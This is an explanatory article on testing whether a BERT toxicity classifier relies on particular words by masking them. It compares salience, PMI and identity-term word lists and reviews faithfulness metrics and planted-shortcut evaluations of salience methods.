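# Masking toxic words to test whether a text classifier depends on them

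## Toxicity classifiers, salience scores and tests that remove words

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores a piece of writing, usually an online comment, from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. Website operators can use the score to hide comments or to choose which ones a moderator reads first. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) define a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave a ...".

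A developer cannot tell from the probability of "toxic" alone which words produced it. Salience methods try to show this by scoring how important each token (a word or piece of a word that a language model reads as one unit) is to the prediction. A display can then highlight the highest-scoring tokens. These highlights can be wrong. One way to check them is to replace the highlighted words with a placeholder, called the mask token, run the classifier again and measure how far the probability of "toxic" falls. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) applies this check to a classifier of Wikipedia comments, masking the same short list of words across thousands of comments and comparing the drop with the drops for two other lists.

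### From a comment to a probability

The classifier first computes a raw score z, which can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function then squeezes z into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Solving for z gives z = log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of "toxic". A z of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a z of 2 to 0.88 and a z of 4 to 0.98. Some classifiers instead compute one raw score per label and convert the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax. With only two labels, this is equivalent to applying the sigmoid to the difference between the two scores.

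The sigmoid is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so a small drop in probability can hide a large change in the raw score z. Suppose that masking a word lowers z by 2. The probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27 if z started at 1, but only from 0.998 to 0.982 if z started at 6.

The meaning of the probability depends on the labels in the training data. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, who collected the Wikipedia comments used in much of this research, distinguish two cases in *Ex Machina* (2016). A classifier trained on the majority verdict for each comment estimates the chance that most annotators would object to the comment, while one trained on the share of annotators who objected estimates that share.

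They extracted 63 million comments posted on Wikipedia's discussion pages from 2004 to 2015 and had crowd workers label 115,737 of them, with at least ten people judging each comment. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, a majority of annotators saw a personal attack in only 0.9%, which was too few to train on. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, written around the time of the block. A majority saw an attack in 16.9% of these added comments and in 11.7% of the whole collection. Annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

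Those labels record personal attacks and harassment. Toxicity is a separate label on comments from the same source. Dixon and colleagues trained on 127,820 comments with toxicity labels, and 9.6% of their 31,866 test comments were toxic. Ebert and colleagues call their data "Wikipedia Toxicity Subtypes". The machine-learning library TensorFlow lists a dataset of that name in its catalogue, with 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments. A majority vote determined each comment's yes-or-no label.

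About 10% of the comments in the Ebert experiment are toxic, so a program that called every comment non-toxic would be right about 90% of the time. The classifier reaches 93% accuracy, only about three percentage points higher.

### Where the mask token comes from

The classifier in that experiment is a version of BERT, a language model from Google. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes training the model in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. The training procedure picks 15% of the token positions at random, and the model predicts the original token at each of them from the words on both sides. The procedure replaces 80% of the picked tokens with the mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. About 12% of all tokens therefore become masks.

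Fine-tuning then trains the model on labelled examples of the task. BERT puts a special token at the start of every input and uses the vector it computes for that token as a summary of the text. A new output layer turns this vector into scores for the labels, and training adjusts every parameter in the model, including those in the new layer.

Fine-tuning texts, unlike pretraining texts, contain no masks. Devlin and colleagues name this mismatch as a drawback of their method, and they introduced the random and unchanged tokens to reduce it. BERT was pretrained to fill in masked words, but no comment in the toxicity data ties the mask token to either label, so a masked comment is out of distribution for the fine-tuned classifier. Part of any drop in probability in a masking test may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing word.

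### Faithful and plausible highlights

Ebert and colleagues list four common families of salience methods. Gradient methods compute how much the output would change if a token's numerical representation changed slightly. Attention methods use the weights with which the model mixes information between tokens. Perturbation methods such as LIME run the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fit a simple, readable model to the results. Occlusion methods hide part of the input and measure how the output changes.

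The families often disagree, and looking at the highlights does not settle which one is right. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if people find it sensible, for instance because it picks the words they would have picked, and faithful if it picks the words the model relied on. Toxic comments on Wikipedia tend to be short, and Dixon and colleagues found their classifiers sensitive to length. A highlight on the word "idiot" would look reasonable even if the classifier had relied mostly on the comment's shortness.

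Removal tests are meant to measure faithfulness. If a prediction depends on a word, removing that word should lower the predicted probability. A developer who runs the test reasons in reverse, inferring dependence from the drop. This inference is only as reliable as the assumption that nothing else about the altered text caused the drop.

### From leaving out one word to ERASER

The idea is older than BERT. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko explained predictions on tabular data by leaving out one value at a time. They measured a value's contribution as the original prediction minus the average prediction when that value varies. Researchers call this kind of measure a leave-one-out score.

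Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the same approach to neural networks that process text. They erased a word, measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, and averaged this change over all the test examples that contain the word. Averaging makes the score a description of the model rather than of one sentence. On sentences from film reviews, "masterpiece" ranked as the most important word for their most accurate network.

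Some of the scores were negative, meaning that the network did better without the word. One such word was "bonehead", in a reviewer's praise for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The network had trouble with this use because the word is an insult nearly everywhere else. Li and colleagues also trained a second program to search for the smallest set of words whose removal flips the decision, which tests the joint effect of several words.

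ERASER turned removal into a standard measurement. It is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer, and it comes with two metrics of faithfulness. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full text x, and r for the words that an explanation picked out. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

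High comprehensiveness means that removing the selected words lowers the predicted probability substantially. For sufficiency, a value near zero is good, because it means that the selected words alone produce almost the same probability as the full text.

Suppose a classifier gives the comment "Stop editing this page, you idiot" a 0.95 probability of being toxic. The table shows how the metrics would score three different explanations of this prediction. The comment and probabilities are invented.

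| Words picked | Probability without them | Probability from them alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| "you idiot" | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.73 | −0.01 |
| "page" | 0.96 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.91 |

The negative sufficiency in the second row means that the classifier is slightly more confident when it gets only the insult. The negative comprehensiveness in the third row means that it is slightly more confident without "page", which suggests that "page" is not the reason for the prediction.

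Most salience methods give every token a score, so DeYoung and colleagues need a cut-off to decide which tokens to remove. They either take as many top tokens as people marked on average in that dataset, or remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the drops in the model's confidence. With the second procedure, on film reviews, attention scores matched the human markings better than LIME did (agreement scores of 0.417 and 0.280), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129), so attention was more plausible but less faithful. Random scores still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.058. Since removing arbitrary words also lowers the model's confidence somewhat, a drop means little without another to compare it with.

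Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied the two metrics to words that people had marked, including the personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. They treat comprehensiveness as a measure of necessity, and they subtract the sufficiency difference from 1, so higher sufficiency scores are better. Their classifier predicted "no attack" when it received no text. For the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one", an explanation that marked nothing therefore scored 0.971 for sufficiency and 0 for comprehensiveness. Deleting words from a harmless comment only moves such a classifier towards the answer it already gives, which is a good reason to run removal tests on toxic comments.

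Their remedy is to divide the comprehensiveness of an explanation by the drop in probability from deleting the whole text. If the invented classifier gave an empty comment a probability of 0.03, the largest possible drop would be about 0.92, and "idiot" alone would account for 0.65 / 0.92, or 71% of it.

Ebert and colleagues model their masking test on comprehensiveness, with two changes. They replace each word with a mask token, which marks the gap in the model's input, whereas Carton and colleagues delete the words. They also use a seed list, a fixed list of words for all comments, whereas ERASER uses the words in each text's explanation. The test therefore gives an average drop for each word and each list, which describes how the classifier behaves in general.

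### Why developers run the test

A classifier can score well on a test set by relying on a shortcut, a simple rule such as "this word means toxic" that works on most of the data but fails elsewhere. The 93%-accurate classifier labelled "dogs pee more than they poo" toxic. Ebert and colleagues suspect that it reacted to "pee" regardless of context, and the word does appear in abuse in the most similar training comments.

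Shortcuts do more damage when the word names a group of people. Early classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues traced this to the data, where "gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If about a tenth of all comments are toxic, around 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, so treating the word as a sign of toxicity would usually have been correct during training. The BERT classifier has a similar weakness in at least some sentences. It gave a probability of 0.85 to "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists possible origins for such associations: who uses the platform, the labellers' prejudices, and how comments were selected for labelling.

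Whether a biased score treats anyone unfairly depends on how a site uses it. Dixon and colleagues describe three cases. If a site deletes everything above a threshold, people will find it harder to discuss any subject in which the word "gay" comes up naturally. If moderators review all comments before publication and start with the highest scores, comments with the word may appear sooner and other comments later. If the site publishes the reviewed comments in one batch, the bias may have no effect on the writers. A masking test can show a developer that a single word is moving the score, but it can't show which of these cases applies.

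Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes two removal tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, as the common way to test whether highlights are faithful, but warns that removing words can make the input less like normal text and remove useful context.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, use masking to make language models produce less toxic text. They let a model continue 2,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic language and score each continuation with an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier. Then they remove or mask one token at a time and score the text again. A token counts as toxic if the score falls by at least a fixed threshold. They use the language model's internal states at those tokens to work out which directions to suppress when it generates text. Because the drop in score determines which tokens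 count as toxic, any quirk in how the classifier responds to a missing word carries over into the changes they make to the language model.

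## How the lists of words to be masked are made

A masking test starts from a list of words, and the size of the drop depends on which words are on it. Ebert and colleagues compare three seed lists, one taken from the classifier's salience scores, one from word counts in the training data, and one from earlier research on bias.

| Seed list | Made from | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated salient terms | Salience scores in toxic training comments | fuck, fucking, shit, stupid, idiot, bitch, suck, asshole, ass, dick |
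| PMI | Counts of words and labels | fuck, fucking, nipple, bitch, suck, sucking, lick, cock, asshole, sucker |
| Identity terms | The list of Dixon and colleagues | atheist, queer, gay, transgender, lesbian, homosexual, feminist, black, white, heterosexual, islam, muslim, bisexual |

The salience and PMI lists share five words. "Stupid" and "idiot" appear only on the salience list, and "nipple" and "lick" appear only on the PMI list. Much of the difference comes from how the lists are built. Both lists are drawn from training comments, but the words are masked in test comments, so the researchers did not choose the words by looking at the comments they tested.

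### Scoring the words in one comment

BERT turns each token into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the version used here. The gradient at a token is another vector of 768 numbers, which give the rate at which the classifier's output changes as each number in the embedding changes. The salience method in the experiment, Grad-L2, takes the length of this gradient as the token's score:

s_i = ‖∂f/∂x_i‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₇₆₈²)

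Here f is the output, x_i is the embedding of token i, and g₁ to g₇₆₈ are the components of the gradient. The gradient's length is the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves slightly in any direction. A high score means the output is sensitive to small changes in that token's embedding.

For Grad-L2, it hardly matters whether f is the log-odds z or the probability p. By the chain rule, ∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x_i, so switching from z to p multiplies every score in a comment by the same factor, p(1 − p). This factor is only about 0.02 when p = 0.98, but the ranking of the words stays the same.

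A Grad-L2 score is a length, which is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word pushes the prediction towards "toxic" or away from it. In the invented comment "You idiot, but thanks for the source", both "idiot" and "thanks" could get high scores. Masking each word can distinguish them, because the probability of "toxic" should fall without "idiot" and may well rise without "thanks".

### From many comments to ten words

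To get from single comments to a list, Ebert and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They give each comment a vector r with one entry for every token in BERT's vocabulary. The entry is the token's Grad-L2 score in that comment, or 0 if the token is absent. If a token occurs more than once, its highest score counts.
2. They keep the five largest entries and set all others to 0.
3. They divide the vector by its length, which gives r̂ = r / ‖r‖.
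4. They average these vectors over all T toxic training comments, so that token j gets the value A_j = (1/T) · Σ r̂_j.
5. They discard tokens that occur fewer than 20 times in the training set and keep the ten with the highest averages.

Step 3 divides the raw scores because they are not comparable between comments. The division also removes the factor p(1 − p) and makes the squares of the five entries add up to 1. A word with nearly all of a comment's salience gets a value close to 1, while five equally salient words each get 1/√5, or about 0.45.

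The following example uses three invented comments and keeps the top two tokens instead of five.

| Comment | Highest raw scores | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot" | idiot 4, you 3 | idiot 0.80, you 0.60 |
| "Stupid idiot, leave it alone" | stupid 8, idiot 6 | stupid 0.80, idiot 0.60 |
| "What a scumbag" | scumbag 12, what 5 | scumbag 0.92, what 0.38 |

The averages over the three comments are 0.47 for "idiot", 0.31 for "scumbag", 0.27 for "stupid", 0.20 for "you" and 0.13 for "what". "Scumbag" has the highest score of any word both before and after scaling, yet "idiot" comes first because it appears in two comments. The average counts a zero for every comment in which a word is absent or falls outside the top tokens. It is therefore a product:

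A_j = (share of toxic comments with the word among the top tokens) × (its mean scaled score in those comments)

For "idiot" this is 2/3 × 0.70.

In a large dataset, the share matters far more than in the example. If a tenth of the 159,571 training comments are toxic, T is about 16,000. A word that reaches the top five in 20 of them can average at most 20/16,000, or 0.00125, however high its scores are. A word that reaches the top five in 800 comments with a middling score of 0.5 averages 0.025, twenty times as much. The procedure therefore selects words that are both frequent and salient, and would leave out a rare slur even if its presence almost guaranteed that the classifier would label a comment toxic. A developer looking for such words could average only over the comments that contain them, which would put "scumbag" first in the example.

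Ebert and colleagues also compare frequency in the test data, counting 475 occurrences in toxic comments for the salience list and 279 for the PMI list. They consider the higher count an advantage because a frequent word affects more predictions.

The lists contain tokens, and BERT splits unusual words into several tokens. It splits "fuckin" into "fuck" and an ending, so salience from that spelling counts towards "fuck". The special tokens that mark the start and end of a comment also get salience scores and can be among the top five. For "dogs pee more than they poo", the five highest-scoring tokens are "pee", "dogs", "po" and the two markers. The cut-off of five does not seem critical, as keeping the scores of all tokens gave similar results in most of the paper's experiments.

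Ebert and colleagues name as a limitation that the vectors discard word order. A list of single tokens cannot include an insult made up of several words that are harmless on their own. Their classifier of film reviews illustrates this problem because it relied on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which no single token conveys the verdict.

### The PMI list

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

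PMI(w; toxic) = log [ P(w, toxic) / (P(w) · P(toxic)) ] = log [ P(toxic | w) / P(toxic) ]

The right-hand form shows that only one property of the word matters, namely the share of its comments that are toxic. How many comments contain it has no effect. Suppose that 10% of all comments are toxic, and compare two words, using natural logarithms:

| Comments with the word | Toxic among them | Share | PMI |
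|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% | log 10 = 2.30 |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% | log 9.5 = 2.25 |

The rare word ranks higher, although the evidence for it is much weaker. If 86% of the comments with that word were toxic in the long run, there would still be a 5% chance that all 20 in the sample were toxic. Its true PMI would then be log 8.6, or 2.15, and it should rank below the common word. For a word with 2,000 comments, the sampling error of the toxic share is only about half a percentage point.

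A PMI of 2.30 is also the highest possible value in this example, and every word that occurs only in toxic comments reaches it. Without a minimum count, the top of the list would fill with misspellings and names that appeared once in an insult. Ebert and colleagues require at least 20 occurrences for this list as well. The requirement affects this list much more than the salience list, where rare words score low anyway.

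This probably explains why "nipple" and "lick" are on the PMI list and "stupid" is not. People also write "stupid" in comments that annotators label non-toxic, and each such comment lowers the word's PMI. For example, one test comment labeled non-toxic includes the phrase "how stupid some americans really are", and the classifier called it toxic. "Stupid" can still remain on the salience list because that list draws only on toxic comments.

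PMI takes little compute because it needs no classifier, but it describes only the data. Ebert and colleagues prefer salience because a model does not pick up every correlation in its training data. A model may also rely on a word that has a low PMI. In the film reviews, "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so its PMI is unremarkable. When the researchers grouped negatively classified reviews by their salience vectors, 98% of the reviews in one group contained a numerical rating. When they grouped the reviews by PMI, the highest share in any group was 12%.

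### The identity terms

Dixon and colleagues' list contains 13 words. Most name groups defined by sexual orientation, gender identity, religion or race. The list also includes "feminist" and the name of a religion, "Islam". The words "black" and "white" often refer only to colours. None of the 13 words is toxic in itself, and they were chosen without using salience scores or counts in the Ebert data.

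Unlike the other two lists, this one therefore tests a suspicion that people already had about toxicity classifiers. A large drop in probability after masking these words would be a warning of bias. The suspicion had a basis in Dixon and colleagues' data, where "gay" is six times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, so its PMI is log 6, or 1.79. That is a strong association, but well below the 2.25 in the table above, so a list of the ten highest PMI values would easily miss the word. A developer who wants to test identity terms has to list them by hand.

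### Checking salience scores with planted words

The salience list is only as good as the scores used to make it. These scores can be compared with words that people have marked as toxic, but people often disagree about which words are toxic. For *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) asked three annotators per post to mark the toxic passages in about 11,000 posts that earlier raters had found toxic. In about 5,000 of these posts, no passage was marked by a majority of the annotators. Some posts are toxic as a whole, for instance because they are sarcastic, and masking words from any fixed list would reveal little about those.

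Agreement with people would show only that the scores are plausible, not that they are faithful. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by planting the words themselves. The masking experiment uses Grad-L2 because of that paper's results, and Ebert and Filippova worked on both.

The researchers invent tokens that occur nowhere in the data. They copy randomly chosen comments, insert the new tokens at random positions and label each copy according to a rule, whatever the comment says. Adding these copies makes the training set 20% larger. They train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data, and test both on comments that all contain the planted rule. Across three datasets and three kinds of rule, the BERT models trained on mixed data averaged 99.9% on these tests, while those trained on the original data got 50%, no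 better than chance, as expected. This shows that the models trained on mixed data use the planted tokens and that nothing else in the text would have been enough.

The rules are of three kinds:

- **Single token:** one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two tokens both appear, and the label depends on which comes first.

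For the rules that need two tokens, the researchers also insert just one of the tokens into some of the original comments and leave the labels unchanged. This prevents the model from predicting the label from a single planted token.

A good salience method should rank the planted tokens highest. Bastings and colleagues measure precision, the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the rule, where k is 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the others. A method that always finds one token of a pair but misses the other has a precision of 0.5. The table shows the results for BERT on the Wikipedia toxicity data.

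| Salience method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-L2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients from mask tokens | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients from zero vectors | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Mean of the gradient's components | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, an input that stands for missing information, and moves to the real comment in small steps. It averages the gradients along the way and takes the dot product of this average with the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline. The result has a sign, but it depends heavily on the baseline, as the table shows, and also on the choice of output. With mask tokens as the baseline, using the probability instead of the log-odds lowers the precision for a single token from 0.70 to 0.28.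 This is because the factor p(1 − p) changes along the path, so it does not cancel out as it does for Grad-L2.

The method in the last row of the table uses the same gradients as Grad-L2 but takes the mean of each gradient's components instead of its length, so positive and negative components cancel. A gradient of (3, −3, 1, −1) has a mean of 0 and a length of 4.5, so a token can score zero even when the output is very sensitive to it.

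The result holds for BERT but not for every network. With an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, Grad-L2 reached only 0.37, 0.54 and 0.56 on the same three rules. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Without planted tokens, a developer has little basis for choosing between methods that disagree. Bastings and colleagues show a sentence from a film review in which Grad-L2 gives "eastwood" the highest score of all tokens, LIME gives it the lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to react to actors' names could read these scores as evidence for or against that suspicion. The methods may disagree partly because Grad-L2 scores have no sign. LIME's scores do, so its lowest score goes to the token that counts most against the prediction, and such a token could well have a large gradient.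 Masking "eastwood" would show whether it raises or lowers the classifier's score for the prediction.

### Newer tests of salience methods

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of salience methods, considers planted shortcuts important because they provide a known answer about what the model relies on, which human markings cannot do. But planted tokens are an easy case, because they always determine the label and one training example in six contains the rule. Real toxic words are less reliable. Ebert and colleagues found that about half of the film reviews with numerical ratings did not end up in the ratings group, mostly because Grad-L2 had put at most one digit among the top five tokens.

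Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted weaker signals. They inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, then trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. With the names in 0.3% of the training reviews, adding the misleading name to a test review lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points. LIME separated the planted names from random names better than integrated gradients did, which agrees with the order in the table above. A new method that traces the label back through the model's attention did at least as well as LIME. The comparison did not include Grad-L2.

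Methods that fit a linear model, as LIME does, did less well in *XAI-Units* (2025), which tests five methods on a language model fine-tuned to react to a trigger word. The best results came from removing parts of the input one at a time and from Shapley sampling, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) points out a weakness of removing one part at a time. If either of two words is enough for the prediction, removing one changes little, because the other remains. Delaunay planted rules of this kind in tests of models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, recovered 57% to 82% of the interactions between such triggers when it worked with probabilities, and 89% to 100% when it worked with log-odds. One trigger already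 brings the probability close to its maximum, so a second hardly changes it. A masking test has the same problem when a comment contains several insults.

*ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the high rank of gradient lengths. It compares highlights from a Chinese toxicity classifier with passages that people had marked, and scores the overlap in characters from 0 to 100. Integrated gradients scored 50, LIME 48 and a variant of Grad-L2 43. But this variant multiplies the gradient by the embedding before taking the length. The test also measures agreement with people, not which method best identifies what the classifier used.

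The closest recent check of Grad-L2 itself is *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, in which Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of salience methods on hate-speech classifiers. They replaced the name of a group in a comment with the names of other groups and recorded how much the prediction changed. A useful salience method should give the name a high score in the comments where the change is large. Grad-L2 was among the best methods, and taking the mean of the same gradients was much worse, as in the planted-word tests. For BERT, however, hiding one token at a time worked best. It took 0.33 seconds per comment, against 0.026 for a gradient, so scoring 16,000 toxic comments would take about an hour and a half instead of seven minutes. This is a practical reason to choose the words with gradients and then mask only those.

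Wang and colleagues also measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency by masking tokens. For race bias, they found no clear link between these metrics and how well a method detected biased predictions. Methods that averaged the gradient sometimes got better masking scores than those that took its length, but were consistently worse at finding the bias. A developer choosing a salience method to look for bias against identity terms should therefore test it by swapping those terms, rather than rely on comprehensiveness alone.

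## Masking the words and comparing the drops between lists

Ebert and colleagues run the masking test on their 93%-accurate classifier, a BERT-base model with about 109 million parameters. They take 8,858 toxic test comments and go through each list one term at a time, masking every occurrence of "idiot", for example, and recording the probability drop. They leave the other words in the comment unmasked, even those on the same list.

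| Seed list | Terms | Count | Mean probability drop | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity terms | 13 | 55 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| PMI | 10 | 279 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Aggregated salient terms | 10 | 475 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

The standard deviations show how much the drop varies between terms in the same list. The researchers interpret the results as support for aggregated salience, because its list has the largest drop and the highest count. But masking words from any of the three lists lowers the probability, so their argument depends on the differences between lists. The drop for the salience list is 0.12 larger than for the PMI list and 0.22 larger than for the identity terms.

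### How the drops become one average

Ebert and colleagues print a formula only for the reverse test, in which they add words to non-toxic comments. The masking version below is a reconstruction. Let D_s be the set of toxic comments that contain the term s, n_s the number of comments in that set, and x∖s the comment x with every occurrence of s masked. The drop for one term is

drop(s) = (1/n_s) · Σ [p(x) − p(x∖s)], summed over the comments x in D_s

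and the drop for a list S with |S| terms is

drop(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ drop(s), summed over the terms s in S

The average for a term must cover only the comments that contain it. Masking the term doesn't change the other comments, so they would add only zeros. The highest count, 475, is 5.4% of 8,858, so an average over all the comments could not exceed 0.054, far below the reported 0.34.

It is less certain that every term has the same weight in the average for masking. The reconstruction assumes this because the formula for adding words weights terms equally and the standard deviations treat each term as one observation. The alternative would be to pool the comments for all the terms, which gives frequent terms more weight. For example, if one term occurs in 100 comments with an average drop of 0.40 and another occurs in 4 comments with an average drop of 0.10, the simple average is 0.25 but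 the pooled average is 0.39.

The drops also depend on which comments count as toxic. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates it, comprehensiveness measures the drop in the probability of whichever class the model predicted for the full text, whereas the masking test always measures the drop in the probability of "toxic". If the 8,858 comments are those that annotators labelled toxic, they include some that the classifier missed, and a comment with a probability of 0.05 can drop by at most 0.05. If they are the comments that the classifier itself called toxic, they all start above 0.5. Either is possible. In the version of the dataset that TensorFlow lists, 8,858 comments would be 13.8% of the test set, but Ebert and colleagues put the toxic share at about 10%. They may have used another version, or the classifier may call too many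 comments toxic.

### Probability, log-odds or changed decisions

The drop in probability depends on the comment's starting probability as well as on the masked word. The table shows this for a word that always lowers the log-odds by 2 when masked.

| Log-odds before | Probability before | Probability after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.38 |
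| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.46 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.10 |

A list therefore does badly if its words occur in comments that the classifier already classifies with very high confidence, such as a string of insults, or in comments that it classifies as harmless.

Ebert and colleagues do not report the starting probabilities, so the gaps between the lists could be larger or smaller in log-odds. For a single comment, a drop of 0.12 in probability is a fall of 2.1 in log-odds from a starting probability of 0.98, but only 0.5 from 0.60. A drop of 0.34 is a fall of 3.3 from 0.98 and 1.5 from 0.60. The order of the lists could reverse if the comments with identity terms started near 0.98 and the comments with salient terms near 0.60. The opposite is more likely, since comments with swear words should get the higher scores. In that case, the probability scale understates the gap between the salience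 list and the identity terms.

Singh and colleagues use a fixed cut-off to decide whether a token is toxic, and this has the same problem. With a cut-off of 0.2, the word in the table would count as toxic in a comment whose score started at 0.731 but not in one that started at 0.982. The procedure could therefore miss toxic words in the most toxic texts.

Log-odds avoid this. In a test of explanations for a sentiment model, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) deletes the only sentiment word in a sentence and measures the change as a difference in logits, the raw scores of the labels. With two labels, the difference between their logits is the log-odds. But log-odds exaggerate changes near 0 and 1, so a few comments with extreme scores can dominate an average. For example, a fall from 0.9999 to 0.99 is 4.6 in log-odds, more than any of the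 falls above, although no moderator would treat the comment differently.

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) records only whether the predicted label changes. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.731 to 0.269 counts as 1 and a fall from 0.982 to 0.881 counts as 0. This suits a site that hides every comment scoring above the threshold, but it ignores score changes that don't cross it.

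A developer can compute all three measures from the same runs, because they use only the probabilities before and after masking. If masking the salience list causes the largest drop on all three, the choice of scale cannot explain the difference.

### The words that the PMI and salience lists share

The five words that the two lists share have the same drops on both, because the classifier and the comments are the same. If the list means are simple averages over terms, the whole gap between the lists must come from the other five words on each. The ten drops add up to 3.4 on the list with a mean of 0.34 and to 2.2 on the list with a mean of 0.22. The difference is 1.2, so the five unshared words on the first list must have drops that average 0.24 more than those on the second.

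The standard deviations narrow this down further. When a list is split into two halves of five words, the means of both halves are equally far from the list mean, and no farther than the list's standard deviation. The shared words must therefore average at least 0.34 − 0.08 = 0.26 and at most 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.32. These limits also determine the range for the other words, to within a hundredth or two because of rounding.

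| Words | Mean drop if the shared words average 0.26 | Mean drop if they average 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the salience list: shit, stupid, idiot, ass, dick | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| On both lists | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Only on the PMI list: nipple, sucking, lick, cock, sucker | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The words with the largest drops are missing from the PMI list, which does worse than the salience list because it includes words such as "nipple" and "lick". This fits how the lists were made, because PMI favors rare words, which displace common ones such as "idiot" and "stupid". Raising the minimum from 20 occurrences to 200 might remove some of the words with the smallest drops from the PMI list and bring it closer to the salience list. Ebert and colleagues compare salience with only one PMI list, so a developer who wants to know whether salience is worth the extra computing should try several minimums.

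The individual drops would also allow a test of the gap that assumes nothing about their distribution. There are 252 ways to divide the ten unshared words into two groups of five. If only a few of these divisions produce a gap as large as 0.24, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the actual division produces the largest gap, the one-sided p-value is 1/252, or 0.004.

This reasoning fails if the researchers pooled the comments. Frequent words would then have more weight, and the salience list could show the larger drop partly because its strongest words are common. The shared words would still add the same total to both lists, but they would make up a larger share of the PMI list.

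### What the counts refer to

Ebert and colleagues describe the count as the number of occurrences of all the seed terms, which sounds like a total for each list. If so, the salience words occur in at most 475 of the 8,858 toxic comments (5.4%), and the identity terms in at most 55 (0.6%). Those figures would be surprisingly low for some of the most common insults in English.

The reading is doubtful because, in the same paper, the researchers report 487 test comments that mention "gay". In Dixon and colleagues' data, about 60% of the comments with this word were toxic. At that rate, about 290 toxic test comments would contain "gay", more than five times the 55 counted for all 13 identity terms together. If 55 were the total, at most 11% of the comments with "gay" could be toxic, which is about the share among comments in general, so the word would not be a sign of toxicity in these data.

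The numbers fit much better if the count is an average per term. The identity terms would then occur 13 × 55 = 715 times in toxic comments, easily enough to include the 290 comments with "gay". The PMI words would occur 2,790 times and the salience words 4,750 times. If no comment contained more than one occurrence of a salience word, these words would appear in 54% of the toxic comments. The true share must be lower, because many comments contain several insults or repeat the same one.

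Under either reading, the counts show how much a list matters for the data as a whole. Multiplying the count by the mean drop gives a rough measure of the total fall in probability:

| Seed list | Count × mean drop |
|---|---|
| Identity terms | 7 |
| PMI | 61 |
| Aggregated salient terms | 162 |

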